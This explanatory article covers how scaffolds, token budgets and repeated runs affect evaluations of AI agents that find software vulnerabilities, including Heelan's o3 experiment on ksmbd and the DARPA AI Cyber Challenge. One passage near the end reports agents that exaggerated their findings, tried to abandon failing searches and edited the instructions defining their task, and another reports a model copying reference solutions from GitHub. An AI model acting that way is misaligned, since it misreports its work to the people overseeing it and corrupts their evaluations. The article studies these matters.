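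Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among similarly strong models. For example, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents make changes to real software, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models in SEAL were only 4.9 points apart.

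These figures come from a leaderboard published by a vendor, Morph, and the scaffolds differ in too many ways to show what caused the gap. The benchmark was also flawed, and Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They found that a frontier model with internet access had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it still solved only 237 of those tasks. A scaffold with web access could therefore have had an unfair advantage, though it is unclear whether this affected the two scores for Opus 4.5.

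Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment that tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks, with two runs of each combination. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

This ratio depends heavily on what they chose to compare. They picked models that were close together on a leaderboard, and scaffolds that ranged from a bare minimum to one with error recovery and self-checking. They also found that two models changed places between two scaffolds in six of nine comparisons. That is weak evidence that scaffolds favor particular models, because we would expect 4.5 reversals if the models were equally good and luck alone decided their order in each scaffold.

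Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked whether changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the same one. They tested seven models in three widely used scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard programming tasks, rerunning the same model in the same scaffold changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

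They also ran four of the models on a larger set of about 450 tasks. Averaged over those models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2. A single run can easily mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

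Liu and Han did find larger effects in some pairings of model and scaffold. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably in part because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, but on the larger set the two were less than 2 points apart.

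Dan and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds, running each combination once on the 642 tasks of their repaired benchmark. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could help them little. Across the nine combinations, the model accounted for 2.7% of the variance in outcomes and the scaffold for 0.3%, roughly the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found.

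*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, testing ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. No scaffold was best for every model.

| Study | Models × scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per combination | Gap between a model's best and worst scaffold |
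|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 | 2 | 8.5 to 13 points |
| Liu and Han, larger set | 4 × 3 | About 450 | 1 or 2 | About 2 to 9 points |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 | 1 | 0.9 to 7.5 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 274 | 1 | 5.0 to 9.5 points, and 39.2 for one model |

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Removing useful parts of a scaffold lowers scores, and some models work badly with some scaffolds. But on programming tasks, switching between mature scaffolds that suit the model seems to change scores by only a few points.

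The scaffold may matter more in vulnerability discovery than in coding. The coding scaffolds all let a model read files, run commands and see the results. Scaffolds for finding vulnerabilities also differ in how they select code, whether they provide an oracle and how they filter reports. Shi and colleagues found a large gap between two scaffolds using Kimi-K2.6, which suggests that these differences matter, and the startup AISLE has argued that the system matters more than the model in security work. But nobody seems to have repeated Liu and Han's comparison, including its unchanged reruns, on a search for unknown vulnerabilities.

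### Why differences in cost matter for a search

The studies found that the choice of scaffold affected cost more than success rates. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode. The model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts with Claude Code and 36 with OpenCode, a difference too small to rule out chance. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in the Pi scaffold, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every scaffold tested.

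A simple scaffold can use more tokens than a complex one. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on average and Claude Code 104. Mini-SWE-agent also used more tokens overall, because each step sends the earlier conversation again and mini-SWE-agent never shortens it.

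When a search needs many runs, a scaffold's cost per run affects its chance of success on a fixed budget. In the earlier example of a bug that 2% of runs find, $1,000 covered 50 runs at $20 each and gave a 64% chance of finding the bug. If another scaffold finds the bug equally often but costs $60 per run, the same budget covers only 16 full runs and gives a 28% chance. The two scaffolds would score the same on a benchmark that allows one attempt per task.

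### The token budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the effect of larger budgets on cyberattack tasks in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. It tested seven models on two simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One requires a 32-step attack on a company's network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Agents have to chain many kinds of action together, so the results are only limited evidence of how well they find vulnerabilities in source code.

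Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so even at best the agent used about six times as many tokens per completed step. Performance grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no plateau.

The model made a bigger difference over the period studied. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average on the 32-step range rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (released August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026). How much a larger token budget helps also depends on the model. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o stopped improving well before 10 million tokens, so giving it more would have helped little.

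More recent models have finished the whole range. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that none could.

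A low token limit can also hide progress from one model to the next. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For models released over the past year, the trend in this measure was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the tasks on which newer models have improved most.

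In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), also from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues kept the scaffold fixed. They ran six models on five benchmarks, with five runs per task, and added data from two earlier sets of cyber tests. They recorded how performance changed as each run used more tokens, which gives a curve instead of a single score. They recommend comparing model generations over a wide range of matched budgets.

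Their results also show that one long run and several short ones can perform differently even when they use the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the agent changes a persistent environment, such as a code repository. In the cyber tests, the system signaled to the agent when it had succeeded. A memory-error detector can do this for some bugs in real software, but no similar signal shows that the code contains no bug, so a real search may waste much more of its budget.

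### GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests and in XBOW's agent

In August 2025, two companies published very different accounts of GPT-5's hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, which reports pre-release testing, that the main version performed about as well as the earlier o3. The tests included 16 runs on each of more than 100 public hacking challenges and 30 runs on each of five simulated networks. Without hints, this version of GPT-5 completed none of the network scenarios. OpenAI added that the results were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

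XBOW, which sells an AI system for penetration testing, replaced the models in its agent with GPT-5. de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, report that the pass rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79% and that the agent broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time. They attribute the gap between their results and OpenAI's to XBOW's platform, which has specialized tools, teams of agents and a central coordinator.

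This is a reasonable explanation, and Naptime shows that such an effect can happen. But the two companies used different baselines as well as different tests. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared it with a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. GPT-5 could be about as good as o3 and much better than that mixture even if the platform gave it no extra benefit. XBOW says only that it "didn't get much joy out of" o3 in its agent. If it had published o3's score, readers could check whether the agent widened the gap between GPT-5 and o3.

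A third set of tests suggests that GPT-5's improvement over o3 could be seen without XBOW's platform. Pattern Labs, an outside company whose results appear in OpenAI's system card, gave GPT-5 up to 50 turns per challenge and tried to get its best performance. GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed. OpenAI's own tests may have been less sensitive to the improvement.

XBOW also has a product to sell, and outsiders cannot inspect the benchmark behind its figures. Its experiment changed only the model, so it measures the value of GPT-5 in XBOW's agent but not the value of the agent itself. XBOW (2026) has since said that it does not evaluate models outside its own workflows.

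### Crossing models, scaffolds and budgets

A crossed design tests every model in every scaffold at every budget. Zhang and colleagues suggest two models and two scaffolds as the minimum. Testing each pairing at two budgets gives eight combinations. In this invented example, the code contains 100 known bugs, and each number is the average count of bugs found over several repeats.

| Model | Plain scaffold, $100 | Specialized scaffold, $100 | Plain scaffold, $1,000 | Specialized scaffold, $1,000 |
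|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 14 | 14 | 22 |
| New | 12 | 30 | 24 | 58 |

A company could truthfully announce that its new system finds 58 bugs where its old one found 10, and it might credit the new model for the increase. Changing only the model adds two bugs with the plain scaffold and a $100 budget, and 36 with the specialized scaffold and a $1,000 budget. Both figures correctly measure the model's contribution, but under different conditions.

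The model and the scaffold interact, which means that the effect of one depends on the other. At $1,000, the specialized scaffold adds 34 bugs for the new model and 8 for the old one. The size of the interaction is the difference between these gains:

(58 − 24) − (22 − 14) = 26

If the interaction were zero, the scaffold would help both models equally, and a report could meaningfully state how many bugs it adds without naming a model. At $100 the interaction is 14, so in this example it also grows with the budget.

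With more than two models or scaffolds, researchers can calculate an interaction for each pairing. Yao and colleagues take a pairing's score, subtract the model's average and the scaffold's average, and add back the overall average. In their data, Qwen3.8-27B averages 52.8, the scaffold Goose averages 62.5 and the overall average is 65.0. If the model and scaffold effects just added up, Qwen in Goose would score about 50.3. It scores 25.9, so the interaction is about −24 points.

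Interactions take many runs to measure precisely because they combine the random error of four results. With two models and two scaffolds, and the same number of runs in each combination, the margin of error for the interaction is twice as large as for the average effect of changing the model. Halving that margin takes four times as many runs. This is one reason to treat the reversals in small studies of scaffolds cautiously.

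Researchers running a crossed experiment may not need separate runs for each budget. If they record when each bug turns up during a $1,000 run, they can see what the run had found after $100. This works if the agent behaves the same way under both limits, but agents that plan around their budget need separate runs. With ten repeats of each, the four $1,000 combinations would cost $40,000, and separate $100 runs would add $4,000.

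A company that cannot run the whole grid can still test its old model in the new scaffold at the new budget. In the example, the old model then finds 22 bugs, so the announcement could compare 58 with 22 instead of with 10. Even this comparison might favor the new model if the engineers developed the scaffold around that model.

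## One hundred runs of o3 on the Linux kernel

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, published by the security researcher Sean Heelan in May 2025, reports how often three models found the same bug in 100 runs each on the same code. While reading the output of one of them, OpenAI's o3, Heelan also came across a vulnerability he had not known about.

The experiment is out of date as a measure of what models can do. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos Preview could find zero-days in every major operating system. But Heelan published his prompts and counted his failures, so readers can judge how strong a conclusion his results support, which they cannot do for Big Sleep.

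### The test

Heelan had been looking for vulnerabilities by hand in ksmbd, a network file server inside the Linux kernel. One that he found, CVE-2025-37778, was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. In this case, the memory held the record of a logged-in user. Heelan considered the bug a good benchmark because it took some thought to find and he could still have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes.

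To choose which code to show the models, he wanted a rule that an automated tool could follow, so that the test would give some indication of how o3 might perform inside one. The server has a separate handler for each type of command it receives. Heelan supplied the handler for setting up a session, the functions it calls, the functions those call, and so on to a depth of three. He also included the code that receives requests and closes connections. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens.

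In his prompt, Heelan told the model to look for use-after-free bugs and described ksmbd, its design and the attacks it should withstand. He also urged the model to report nothing rather than risk a false positive. He had not tested whether this wording helped, and compared writing it to "saying a prayer".

o3 found the bug in 8 of its 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan also reports that o3 saw no bug in 66 runs and that "the remaining 28 reports" were false positives. These numbers add up to 102. Some runs may have produced more than one report, or one of the figures may be a slip. The discrepancy hardly changes the overall picture, but a table with one row per run would have settled it.

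Contamination is unlikely to explain the eight successes, because MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025), the official record of the bug, went public on 1 May, after o3's release.

### What 100 runs can establish

A hundred runs is a lot by the standards of such reports, but eight successes are still few. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a success rate works badly when successes are this rare. For Sonnet 3.7's 3 in 100, it runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative rates. For Sonnet 3.5's 0 in 100, it has zero width, which would wrongly imply that 100 failures are enough to prove the model can never find the bug.

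The Wilson interval avoids both problems. If *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The table applies this formula to Heelan's counts, including a second test of o3 with more code. The last two columns show how many runs would give a 90% chance of finding the bug at least once, based on the formula for repeated runs.

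| Test | Successes in 100 runs | 95% interval for the success rate | Runs for a 90% chance, at the observed rate | Same, at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 | 4% to 15% | 28 | 15 to 55 |
| Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 | 1% to 8.5% | 76 | 27 to about 225 |
| Sonnet 3.5, 3,300 lines | 0 | 0% to 3.7% | Cannot be estimated | 62 or more |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 230 | 42 to about 1,300 |

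At a 1% success rate, 229 runs fall just short of a 90% chance, at 89.99%.

Heelan concluded that, on this benchmark at least, o3 was two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7. Fisher's exact test gives a way to check this. The two models had 11 successes between them in 200 runs. If they were equally good, each success would be as likely to fall among o3's runs as among Sonnet's, and the chance that exactly *k* of them fell among o3's would be

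C(100, k) × C(100, 11 − k) / C(200, 11)

Adding this up for *k* from 8 to 11 gives 10.7%. A split at least as lopsided in Sonnet's favor is equally likely, so two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 21% of the time. The ratio of o3's success rate to Sonnet 3.7's could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 10, so o3 may have been far better or slightly worse.

The evidence that o3 is better than Sonnet 3.5 is much stronger, because two equally good models would produce a split of 8 to 0 less than 1% of the time. But they would produce a split of 3 to 0 about a quarter of the time, so these runs don't establish that Sonnet 3.7 is better than Sonnet 3.5.

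If the true rates were 8% and 3%, Heelan would have needed roughly 350 runs of each model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Repeated runs give a more precise estimate of how often a model finds this one bug, but a model that is good at finding it may be poor at finding the next. For a general comparison of the models, most of the extra runs would be more useful on other bugs. Heelan had several more from his work on ksmbd and planned to report on them separately.

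The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. o3 reasons before it answers, and Sonnet 3.7 could do the same in an optional thinking mode, but Heelan does not say whether he turned it on. He describes Sonnet's reports as more like a stream of thought than o3's. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB* suggested that Sonnet's thinking was mixed into its report because there was no separate place for it. Heelan also does not say how many false positives Sonnet produced, so readers cannot compare how much work it takes to check each model's output.

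### More code and a new bug

Heelan next gave o3 the handlers for every command and the connection code, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens in total. If o3 could handle this much code at once, an automated tool could give it whole files. In 100 runs, o3 found the known bug once.

If the amount of code made no difference, the chance of a gap as large as 8 to 1 would be about 3.5% by Fisher's test. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain and its cause is unclear. Long inputs may make the model less accurate, but the extra code also gave it other places to look and other things to report. Adding 9,000 lines of unrelated code to the first test would have helped separate these two effects.

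Whole files may be no worse a choice, despite the lower success rate. At the observed rates, a 90% chance of finding the bug takes 28 runs of 27,000 tokens with the right handler, or about 0.8 million input tokens, compared with 23 million for the whole set. But someone who doesn't know where the bug is would have to try every handler. If there were 20 handlers of about the same size, 28 runs on each would use about 15 million tokens. The difference between that and 23 million is small compared with the uncertainty in the success rates. A model given one handler at a time might also miss bugs that involve two of them.

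The choice of context still matters with newer models. In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep tested models on whole files, and Claude Opus and Qwen 3.6 succeeded in opposite cases.

The outputs from the larger test also reported a second use-after-free, now called CVE-2025-37899. When a user logs off on one connection, ksmbd frees that user's record, even though another connection to the same session may still be using it. Heelan's post does not describe triggering the bug on a running system, but NIST's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* provides outside confirmation that it was real, listing it as a resolved vulnerability with the same cause.

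The rate at which o3 found this new bug is less certain than most retellings suggest. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post that shares Heelan's title, puts it at 1 run in 100. A summary recorded by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) puts it at about 1 in 50. Heelan gives an exact count only for the known bug, but his mention of "a report" of the new one suggests a single run.

The 1 in 50 figure seems to come from Heelan's remark that the signal-to-noise ratio was about 1 to 50. He does not define the ratio, which could mean that there were about 50 false reports for each true one, or that two of the 100 runs were useful, one for each bug. The difference matters to someone planning a search, because the first reading concerns how many reports they would have to read and the second how many runs they would have to pay for. In the smaller test, the ratio of true reports to false ones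 was 8 to 28, or 1 to 3.5. If the first reading is right, giving o3 more code increased the number of false reports per true one about 14 times.

Even if exactly one run in 100 found the new bug, 1% would probably be too high an estimate of its success rate. Heelan chose the known bug before he began counting, but he learned of the new one from the same runs used to estimate its rate. Suppose the code contained ten unknown bugs, each with a 0.1% chance of appearing in any run. In 100 runs, there would be a 63% chance of finding at least one. If a single run found one of these bugs, o3 would appear to find it 1% of the time, ten times the true rate. A fresh batch of runs, counting only the new bug, would give a fair estimate.

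The discovery also does not show that o3 was better than a fuzzer, since Heelan did not run one. Fuzzing ksmbd is possible but awkward. Doyensec, a security company that fuzzed it, reports in *ksmbd* (2025) that the server carries information over from one request to the next, which makes results harder to reproduce, and that resetting this information slowed the fuzzer too much to be practical.

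### What Heelan supplied

Heelan writes that he used only the o3 API, with "no scaffolding, no agentic frameworks, no tool use". The last two claims are clearly correct. The model could not open another file, run the code or test a guess, so it had much less help than the models in Naptime.

"No scaffolding" is true only in a narrow sense. A script, which Heelan calls his "experiment harness", combined the code and the prompts, sent them to the model 100 times and saved the answers. More importantly, Heelan did by hand much of what a larger scaffold would have to do.

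| Part of the search | What Heelan supplied | What a system working without him would need |
|---|---|---|
| Target | ksmbd, which he had already been auditing | A way to choose software worth searching |
| Type of bug | Use-after-free | A prompt covering many types, or a separate search for each |
| Code | In the first test, the handler with the known bug; in the second, all the handlers | A way to divide up the code without knowing where the bugs are |
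| Background | A summary of ksmbd and the attacks it faces | The same summary, from documentation or another model |
| Checking | His own reading of the reports | An oracle, or a reviewer who knows the code |

Even in a careful experiment, the rule for selecting code can easily give the model a hint. Heelan chose to follow a handler's calls to a depth of three because that was the depth needed to include all the code relevant to the bug. A depth of two would have left out some of that code, and a depth of five would have given the model more to read, perhaps lowering its success rate. An automated tool could apply the same rule, but it would have to choose the depth without knowing the answer. A fairer test could set the depth using some of the known bugs and measure the success rate on the others.

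In the first test, o3 was given hints about the handler and the type of bug. The second test kept only the hint about the type of bug. o3's success rates of 8% and 1% therefore come from tests that differed in both the help given and the amount of code.

In a Lobsters forum thread about Heelan's post, one commenter compared the benchmark to adjusting a question until a model gives the answer you already know. Heelan says he had not run enough tests to know whether his prompt helped or hurt, which makes extensive tuning unlikely, but he does not say how many trial runs he made before the first hundred. Another commenter objected to calling 8 successes in 100 runs "finding" the bug, but the word seems fair if the number of runs is reported with it.

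Heelan's largest contribution was probably the time he spent checking reports. He gives token counts but no costs. The input for all 100 runs of the larger test was about 10 million tokens. That would have cost $25 at $2.50 per million, the price Willison (2025) gives for GPT-4o and slightly more than o3's price after a cut that June. o3 was more expensive in May, and its output cost extra, so the actual bill was higher. But if there were 50 false reports and Heelan spent ten minutes on each, reading them would have taken more than eight hours. Someone who did not know ksmbd would have needed longer, and might have dismissed the real bug along with the false ones.

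Heelan gives an example of how much depends on the reader. His own proposed fix for the first bug cleared the reference to the user record after releasing it. When he read o3's report on the second bug, he realized that this was not enough, because another connection could use the record between the two steps. He then found that o3 had made the same mistake in some of its earlier reports on the first bug but had pointed out the problem in others. He doubts that he would have read every report closely enough to notice this, given how many were false.

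An automatic check could do some of this work. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that an agent could keep sending requests to ksmbd until the kernel's own memory-error detector reported an error. This would work for many memory bugs, but less reliably for one that depends on the timing of two connections, because the detector reports an error only when the faulty access happens. A failed attempt to trigger the bug would not show that the model's report was false.

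Others who retell the story leave out much of this. Linuxiac's headline, *ChatGPT’s o3 Model Found Remote Zeroday in Linux Kernel Code*, credits only the model, though the article names Heelan. His own title, which begins "How I used o3", is more accurate.

### Whether the new bug was too much like the old one

A reader of Heelan's post objected that the new bug was no surprise, because it was closely related to the benchmark bug. The reader also thought Heelan had discovered it himself while going through the model's false positives.

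The two bugs are similar in that both involve releasing the same user record too early, and both are of the type that the prompt asked for. Similar flaws in ksmbd were public long before o3's release. In May 2023, Zero Day Initiative's *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session User Object Race Condition Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023) described a locking problem involving the logoff command, and *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session Race Condition Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2023), from the same organization, described another locking problem between logging off and setting up a session. Nobody has shown that o3's training data included these advisories, but if it did, they may have steered the model toward the relevant code.

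The resemblance makes the discovery poor evidence that o3 could have found a different kind of flaw in an unfamiliar program. The new bug is still real, and the resemblance does not mean that o3 had seen it before. Heelan had steered the search toward a type of bug that he knew ksmbd contained, as good researchers often do. Project Zero deliberately gave Big Sleep a similar advantage by starting from recent changes.

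On the other hand, the new bug was more than a copy of the old one, because its explanation depended on two connections sharing a session. Heelan had overlooked this when he wrote his fix, even though he had used the same property to trigger an earlier bug in ksmbd, so o3 contributed something that an expert on this code had missed. A better test of how far this ability extends would use the same prompts on several programs, including some with no known bugs of this type, and count the new vulnerabilities found in each.

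Heelan's reply dealt mostly with the reader's other complaint, that language models do not really reason. He said he cared only whether the tool was useful, and that it helped to think of it "like fuzzing where you are sampling from a distribution". On this view, it would not matter if 99% of the output were nonsense, as long as something could filter it out.

Later work on ksmbd has automated more of that filtering. *getting llms drunk to find remote linux kernel oob writes* describes a team of AI agents that found two more vulnerabilities in ksmbd, both published in 2026. A modified 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 found them after a couple of days of repeated searching with an automatic verifier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found them much faster in the same scaffold. The author had to keep the agents from accessing the grader, because every leading model eventually exaggerated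 its findings or tried to abandon a search that was going badly. Some also edited the instructions that defined what to look for.

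## Equal budgets in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

The US defense research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final, which began a month after Heelan's post. The organizers set the budget for the automated systems in advance, and nobody could help a system once it had started. Heelan, by contrast, chose the code, read the reports himself and did not publish his costs.

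Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, analyzed the systems' code and the organizers' records. They include organizers and members of three competing teams, and the winner, Team Atlanta, helped fund the work. They had unusually good access, but also an interest in how the results look.

### The rules of the final

Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Over about 143 hours, the organizers released 53 challenge projects, each a version of a real open-source program in C or Java. Each system had 6 or 12 hours per project and up to eight projects to work on at once, according to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), a report on the winning system. Systems could use the internet only for installation and to reach approved language models.

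The organizers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them by hand, basing them on historical bugs, so that no language model could have seen them in training. In 16 of the projects, a bug could be anywhere in the code. In another 32, the system received a set of recent changes and had to find bugs that those changes introduced. This is a much narrower search, since the changes that contained planted bugs were between 163 and about 1,400 lines long.

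These 48 projects came with entry points, small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to one part of the code. To prove a bug, a system had to submit an input that, when passed through one of these entry points, made the program crash, hang or fail in some other visible way. All the systems therefore had the same oracle, which excluded bugs that cause no visible failure. The remaining five projects had no entry points and did not count toward the scores.

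Proving a vulnerability earned one or two points, and a correct patch earned three to six. Systems could also earn up to a point for judging whether a bug report from another tool was valid, and gain or lose up to seven for grouping related findings. Late submissions earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. Inaccurate teams lost a share of their points on each project. The published penalties fit the formula (1 − r)⁴, where *r* is the fraction of submissions that were correct. This gives a penalty of 6% at *r* = 0.5, 13% at *r* = 0.4 and almost nothing at *r* = 0.9.

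### What the teams found and spent

The counts of proofs and patches below are each team's non-duplicate submissions multiplied by its accuracy, using figures from Zhang, Park and colleagues.

| Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Compute | Models | Total cost per correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $73,900 | $29,400 | $2,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $18,500 | $21,100 | $1,410 |
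| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $20,300 | $11,500 | $940 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $63,200 | $12,200 | $2,690 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $54,900 | $2,900 | $2,060 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $38,700 | $1,100 | $970 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 |

The last column overstates the cost of discovery because the same money also paid for patches. Teams earned points for real bugs as well as planted ones, so dividing a team's proofs by 63 only roughly estimates its recall.

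The final ranking is a poor guide to which teams were best at finding bugs. 42-b3yond-6ug came sixth despite its 41 proofs because it lost most of its patch points to an error in its submission code. Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits without its penalty for inaccurate submissions.

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had first announced 77% because it had counted 70 planted bugs. Correcting that count alone raised the recall by nine points, so the number of planted bugs needs checking even when it is supposedly known. Reproducing the 86% would require running all seven systems, which together spent $359,000, or about $6,650 for each distinct planted bug found, according to program manager Carney's award ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners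 of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*.

The systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with at least one from every team.

The most widely repeated figure from the contest was $152. DARPA called this the average cost "per competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* compared it with what security teams pay now, and a heading in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* called it "$152 Per Fix". But Carney's slides define it as the cost of one success of any kind (a proof, a patch, a judged report or a group of findings), so a single bug could count several times.

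Even on that definition, the figure of $152 per success is hard to reproduce. At that rate, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, but there are only about 430 correct, non-duplicate submissions in the analysis by Zhang, Park and colleagues, or roughly $835 each. Duplicates may explain much of the difference, since Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of one bug.

### How ATLANTIS worked

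Team Atlanta's system, ATLANTIS, started a separate manager for each project so that a failure on one would not stop the others. Each manager built the program, listed its entry points and divided that project's share of the money among several modules. The team reserved a fifth of its compute budget for overhead and planned about 18,000 core-hours for each project, or about seven cents per core-hour.

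Three modules looked for bugs. The C module ran several fuzzers in parallel and shared useful inputs among them, while language models wrote scripts to generate inputs in the format the program expected. The Java module focused on calls to functions that are dangerous if an attacker controls their inputs. The third module worked on both languages and combined fuzzing with several other ways of producing inputs, including a group of AI agents that traced paths through the code, picked out suspicious places and tried to write inputs that would trigger a bug there.

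When a module produced a crash, the manager reproduced it in a copy of the organizers' environment and compared it with earlier crashes. It submitted new crashes and sent them to eight patching agents with different designs.

The surviving logs contain 118 proofs that passed the organizers' automatic check, some of which may be duplicates. The module for both C and Java produced 84, the C module 18 and the Java module 15, and the source of one is unknown. These counts don't measure how much the language models contributed, because the most productive module used both models and fuzzing.

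### How much came from fuzzing

None of the seven entrants was a plain fuzzer or a human team. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted bugs after the contest, giving each entry point 16 cores for up to six hours and repeating the test three times. They suggest that organizers of future contests enter their own baseline systems.

Over the three runs, the fuzzer found 34 of the 63 bugs. It found 30 of the 40 C bugs but only 4 of the 23 Java bugs. The Java programs often needed strictly structured inputs, and some of the Java bugs caused hangs that kept the fuzzer from reaching deeper code. The three runs took 8,906 CPU-hours in total, about half the CPU-hours Team Atlanta had planned for a single project.

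The finalists found 22 bugs that this fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of them. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute this advantage largely to language models. They point out that Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain mostly combined basic fuzzing with language models, and all three found several bugs that fuzzing alone had missed. This is reasonable evidence that the models helped, but nobody has rerun the seven systems with the models switched off, so their contribution can't be quantified.

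Fifteen of the 22 bugs were in projects where the system received a set of changes to examine. As with Big Sleep, the models did best when something had already narrowed the search.

Spending on models was not closely related to the number of bugs found. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and used models for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. It proved only two fewer bugs than Team Atlanta while spending less than a twentieth as much on models, though Team Atlanta had planned to use about a quarter of its model budget for patches.

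The fuzzer in the later test had an advantage over the finalists because it ran only on entry points that led to a planted bug. In the contest, it would have had to try them all. The 48 projects had roughly 770 entry points between them, assuming each version of a program had the same number. Fuzzing each entry point for six hours on 16 cores would take about 74,000 CPU-hours and cost around $5,000 at Team Atlanta's rate. A plain fuzzer could therefore have entered the contest for a small part of the $85,000 compute budget, giving readers a baseline under the same conditions as the finalists. Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that a reliable system using only ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

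### What equal limits did not equalize

The contest gave every team the same spending limit, but no team reached it. Team Atlanta spent 77% of its $135,000 and Lacrosse 6%. The teams' ranking by total spending differed a fair amount from their ranking by score, but spending on models tracked the score closely. A system that breaks down stops both spending and scoring, so this correlation doesn't show that buying more model time produced better results.

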